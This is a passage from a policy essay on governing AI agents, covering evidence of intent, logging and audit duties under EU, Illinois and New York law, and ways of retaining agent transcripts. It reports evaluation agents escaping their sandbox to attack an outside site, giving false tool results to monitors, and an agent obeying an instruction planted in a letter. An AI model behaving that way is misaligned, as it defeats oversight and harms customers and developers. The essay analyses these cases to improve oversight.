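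The work is also expensive. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of computing credits over six days on OpenAI's premises, and still had to rely on AI analysis that it couldn't fully check. Few companies could do this for every serious incident. Keeping prompts and reasoning for this purpose also creates privacy problems.

### Where intent still matters

Ayres and Balkin make an exception for human users, because people do have intentions and a prompt can be evidence of them. If someone designs a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it's true, Ayres and Balkin would treat this as actual malice, the state of mind that defamation law requires. A court would then need the user's prompt, but it might not need the model's reasoning.

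Negligence also depends partly on what a company could have foreseen. If the insurance company's agent had tried to send files to outside addresses 20 times before, the company would find it harder to call the leak a surprise. Records of its reasoning that showed it repeatedly planning such uploads would make that harder still. All these records would be evidence of how much care the people who ran the agent took, though they wouldn't show that the agent had a guilty mind.

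Liability is also less useful before anyone has suffered harm. The failed attempt on 8 May harmed nobody outside OpenAI, so there was no victim to bring a claim, even though it was a good time to investigate. Permission rules can help at this stage, but only where someone has anticipated the route an agent might take, and OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses.

Gervais and Nay (2026) would go further than Ayres and Balkin. In *The Phantom Agent*, they cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. If courts adopted such an approach, the way an agent pursued a goal over a whole run could become relevant evidence, though much of that evidence might come from its actions.

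An agent's reasoning might be used to excuse a harmful act, but investigators can limit that risk as a cautious monitor would, by using reasoning to raise suspicion and never to clear an unauthorised action. In the Hugging Face case, the reasoning was often evidence against the agents. Without it, people could more easily have believed that the agents didn't know they were doing anything wrong.

The two sides are each right about different decisions.

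| Decision | Evidence that matters most | Stronger argument |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to block an action | The action and the authorised purpose | Governing by actions |
| How to contain an attack in progress | Actions and their effects | Governing by actions |
| Who compensates the victim | The harm, who ran the agent and, for negligence, the care they took | Governing by outcomes |
| Whether a user meant to cause harm | The user's prompts | Visibility of the user's intent |
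| What to repair after an incident | Prompts, material the agent read, its reasoning and repeat tests | Intent-level visibility |
| Whether to put the agent back to work | Rates of attempts, reasoning and tests under changed conditions | Both, because strong containment can make up for an uncertain explanation |

OpenAI faced the last of these decisions when it resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. It had repaired the server, which was a reasonable response to a software flaw, but within a day agents found another way to communicate and reach the internet. OpenAI could have kept the evaluations paused until it had a stronger barrier, without any theory about the agents' motives. But to judge whether the repair was enough, it needed to recognise that agents had been trying to get out since May and that impossible tasks were encouraging them.

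## Who must keep records of requests and reasoning, and who may read them?

OpenAI could trace its agents' escape attempts back to May because it had kept the reasoning and actions from past runs. New laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York will require some AI companies to log events, undergo audits or report serious incidents. But the EU and Illinois laws don't list prompts, tool calls or chains of thought among the records companies must keep, and New York's incident reports don't have to include them.

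### Event logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets logging duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that filter job applications or help to run the electricity supply. The current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes that the EU made in July 2026. Four articles matter most here:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.
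- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it runs. They must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop it.
- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.
- **Article 26** gives the deployer, the organisation using the system, the same duty for the logs it controls. The deployer must also assign competent people to oversee the system.

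None of these articles mentions prompts, tool calls or reasoning. The European Commission's *Article 12* details log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

A tool call could still count as an event under Article 12. If an agent rejects job applications through a tool, a log that omits those calls would be little help in monitoring it. It is harder to read Article 12 as requiring a record of the chain of thought. Article 14 requires that a person be able to override or stop the agent, but they can do that without reading its reasoning.

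*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, reads the duty more broadly and argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. On this reading, a company would need better records of how people and the system worked together, which is different from storing the model's reasoning.

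Other articles make the lack of a rule on text a bigger problem. A provider that learns its system presents a risk must immediately investigate the causes, but it may have only event logs. It must keep technical documentation for ten years, so it could still have the design documents long after it has deleted the logs of the run in question. National authorities can request logs that the provider controls, and must treat them as confidential, but they can't get prompts this way if the provider never logged them.

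The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, they apply from 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

Many agents will never come under these rules. An agent that only summarises insurance files for an employee probably isn't high-risk, although one that helps set life insurance prices could be. The Act also excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation, mostly on an unreleased model, so these logging duties probably wouldn't have covered them.

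### Audits and incident reports in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first law in the US to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models. The yearly audits start in 2028 and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train.

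The auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed a safety framework as the law requires. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for this, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking.

Whether this access extends to reasoning will probably depend on what the developer commits to in its framework. Every framework must describe how the developer manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. If a developer says it does this by monitoring chains of thought, an auditor could argue that checking the claim requires reading a sample of them. The argument is weaker if the developer relies on sandboxes and permissions. The law doesn't require the developer to keep transcripts, so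 the relevant ones may no longer exist by the time of the audit.

State officials will see less than the auditor. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years, but it sends the state a redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. So even if an auditor quoted an agent's reasoning in the report, officials might not be able to read the quotation.

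The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description.

One kind of reportable incident is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. Transcripts are well suited to providing evidence of such incidents. In an action log alone, the false tool results that METR found in OpenAI's transcripts might have looked like ordinary faults.

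This could give developers an incentive to keep less text. The 72 hours begin only when the developer has the facts, so a developer that keeps less may discover fewer incidents that it has to report. Whistleblower protection offsets this a little, though employees also need records to read. Those who manage the risk of such incidents can take their concerns to state officials, and the law forbids retaliation if they reasonably believe there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

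### New York's shorter list of duties

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version dropped the third-party audits in earlier drafts but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. IRMI, which publishes information on insurance and risk, says a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer can meet all four requirements without including a prompt, a tool call or any reasoning.

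New York could still add detail to the RAISE Act. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules under the Act, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### What outside evaluators could read

Anthropic and OpenAI have also made voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this.

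An embedded evaluator could be better placed than an Illinois auditor to read reasoning, because someone who works inside the company all year can look at transcripts before the company deletes them. The evaluator's access still depends on terms agreed with the company. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR could read the agents' full reasoning, but the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. A pledge would give useful access to reasoning only if the terms let evaluators choose which transcripts to read, see the raw text instead of summaries, and publish findings the company dislikes.

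| Measure | Status | What the company must keep or report | Outside access to reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Event logs, for at least six months | Authorities can read it if the logs contain it |
| Illinois audit | Binding from January 2028 | Full audit report, for as long as the model is deployed plus five years | The auditor can read it if the audit reasonably requires it |
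| Illinois and New York incident reports | Binding from January 2027 | Date, reasons and a short description | None through the report itself |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluator pledges | Voluntary | Depends on the terms with evaluators | Depends on the terms with evaluators |

### The costs of keeping the text

These laws let most companies decide how much text to keep, and there are good reasons not to keep all of it.

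First, the text is full of personal data. When the insurance company's agent summarises a customer's file, the transcript includes that file, which might describe the customer's illnesses or debts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what the company can do with this second copy. Its data minimisation principle allows an organisation to process only the personal data necessary for its stated purpose. Its storage limitation principle allows the organisation to keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires.

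To meet these tests, the company would need a specific purpose for keeping transcripts, such as investigating security incidents, and not just a feeling that they might be useful one day. It would also need a reason why a record of actions wouldn't be enough, and a deletion date. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force and lets data-protection law override the Act's six-month minimum. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but the EU's institutions are still negotiating them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

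If a company with a high-risk system writes full prompts into the same log as events, it might have to keep the prompts for the six-month minimum that applies to logs, or show that data-protection law requires earlier deletion. If it stores the prompts separately, it can delete them sooner than the events.

Transcripts also expose employees, because someone's prompts show what they worked on, what they didn't understand and perhaps what they asked about their own health. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The Act's high-risk uses include systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If the insurance company used a language model to find careless employees from their transcripts, that monitor could itself be a high-risk system, with its own logs to keep.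 A monitor used only to detect dangerous actions by agents would be easier to defend.

Both the customer and the model provider have trade secrets to protect. A coding agent's transcripts can contain much of a company's source code, and a provider's raw reasoning may help competitors copy its model. The Illinois law lets developers restrict an auditor's note-taking and copying partly to protect such secrets.

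Finally, someone could steal the transcripts that a company keeps to investigate leaks. The planted letter leaks only one customer's file, but an intruder who gained access to every transcript could take every file the agents had read and any passwords they had come across.

Some products limit these risks by default. Claude Code redacts the text of the model's responses in the logs it produces for administrators, unless they change the setting. This keeps sensitive text out of a central log, but nobody can recover it from there later. Claude Code also writes a session transcript that its hooks can read, so a copy may remain on the employee's machine. A company needs to know which copies exist, because an investigator could overlook a forgotten copy that a thief could still steal.

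### Three arrangements for keeping text

If the customer discovers the leak two months after the upload, what the insurance company can find out depends on which of three arrangements it had chosen.

| Arrangement | What remains after two months | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything for six months | All the text the company received, readable by its security team | Only text the provider never returned |
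| Keep text only for flagged sessions | The full text if a monitor flagged the upload, otherwise only the actions | Sessions the monitor missed, and ordinary sessions for comparison |
| Keep actions and seal the text for six months | All actions, plus text that staff can read only with approval | Time, and the freedom to search widely |

If the company keeps everything, the investigator can find the letter, search other sessions for the same sentence and rerun the agent's turn without it. Keeping everything is the hardest arrangement to justify under the GDPR, because the company stores thousands of ordinary sessions and lets its staff read them in case one turns out to matter.

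Keeping text only for flagged sessions removes most of that material. Suppose a monitor had the same error rates on sessions as Claude Code's auto mode had on actions, and 10 of 10,000 sessions were harmful. The company would keep the text of about eight harmful sessions and 40 harmless ones, less than 0.5% of the total. But it would lose the text of the two harmful sessions the monitor missed, which are the ones it would most need to understand.

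Some evidence also lies outside the harmful session. In one of the AgentLoupe tests, an instruction planted during one session took effect in a later one, and a monitor might flag only the later session. If an agent reads a planted instruction and refuses it, a monitor that checks only actions won't flag anything. And without records of ordinary sessions, an investigator can't tell whether a remark that looks strange in the agent's reasoning is unusual for that agent.

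It would help if the company kept all text for 30 days before deleting whatever nobody had flagged, but people often discover incidents later than that. The failed attempt by OpenAI's agent on 8 May came 73 days before OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. By then, a 30-day limit would have erased the text of that attempt unless someone had flagged it, but a 90-day limit would have preserved it.

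Under the third arrangement, security staff work from a log of tool calls, results and refusals, while the prompts and reasoning go into an encrypted store. Opening a session might require a written reason and approval from two people, one of them from outside the team that runs the agent. The system would record each opening and delete the text on a fixed date. After the customer's complaint, the investigator would find the upload in the action log and ask to open that session.

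Reading the letter would then give the investigator a reason to search other sessions for the same sentence, which could mean unsealing thousands of them. Software could do the search and report only the matches, so no one reads the rest. Refused attacks are a bigger problem, because they may leave nothing in the action log to justify opening a session. The company could scan the text for planted instructions before sealing it, and record any alerts in the action log.

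Sealing limits who can read the text but doesn't reduce how much the company stores. The GDPR still applies to encrypted personal data, and anyone who steals the keys can read everything. The action log needs protection too, because a tool call that sends an email may contain the whole message.

Who holds the decryption key also matters. The encrypted reasoning that customers receive is already a kind of sealed record, but a customer investigating whether the provider's model was at fault would have to ask that provider to decrypt it. If the company itself is under suspicion, its managers shouldn't be able to refuse access or delete the text early, so an outside party might need to hold one of the keys.

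For the insurance company, sealed text seems the best of the three, because its agents read sensitive files and the company may not learn of a leak for months. Keeping text only for flagged sessions might suit agents that do low-risk work and can't send anything outside the company. The case for keeping everything is strongest for a developer's own training runs and evaluations, which usually contain less customer data. OpenAI found the roots of the Hugging Face attack only by reviewing millions of past runs, most of which nobody would have thought to flag.

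Whichever arrangement a company chooses, it needs a way to suspend the deletion of records once an investigation starts. The suspension should cover earlier sessions that used the same files, tools or model, since one of those sessions may contain the cause.
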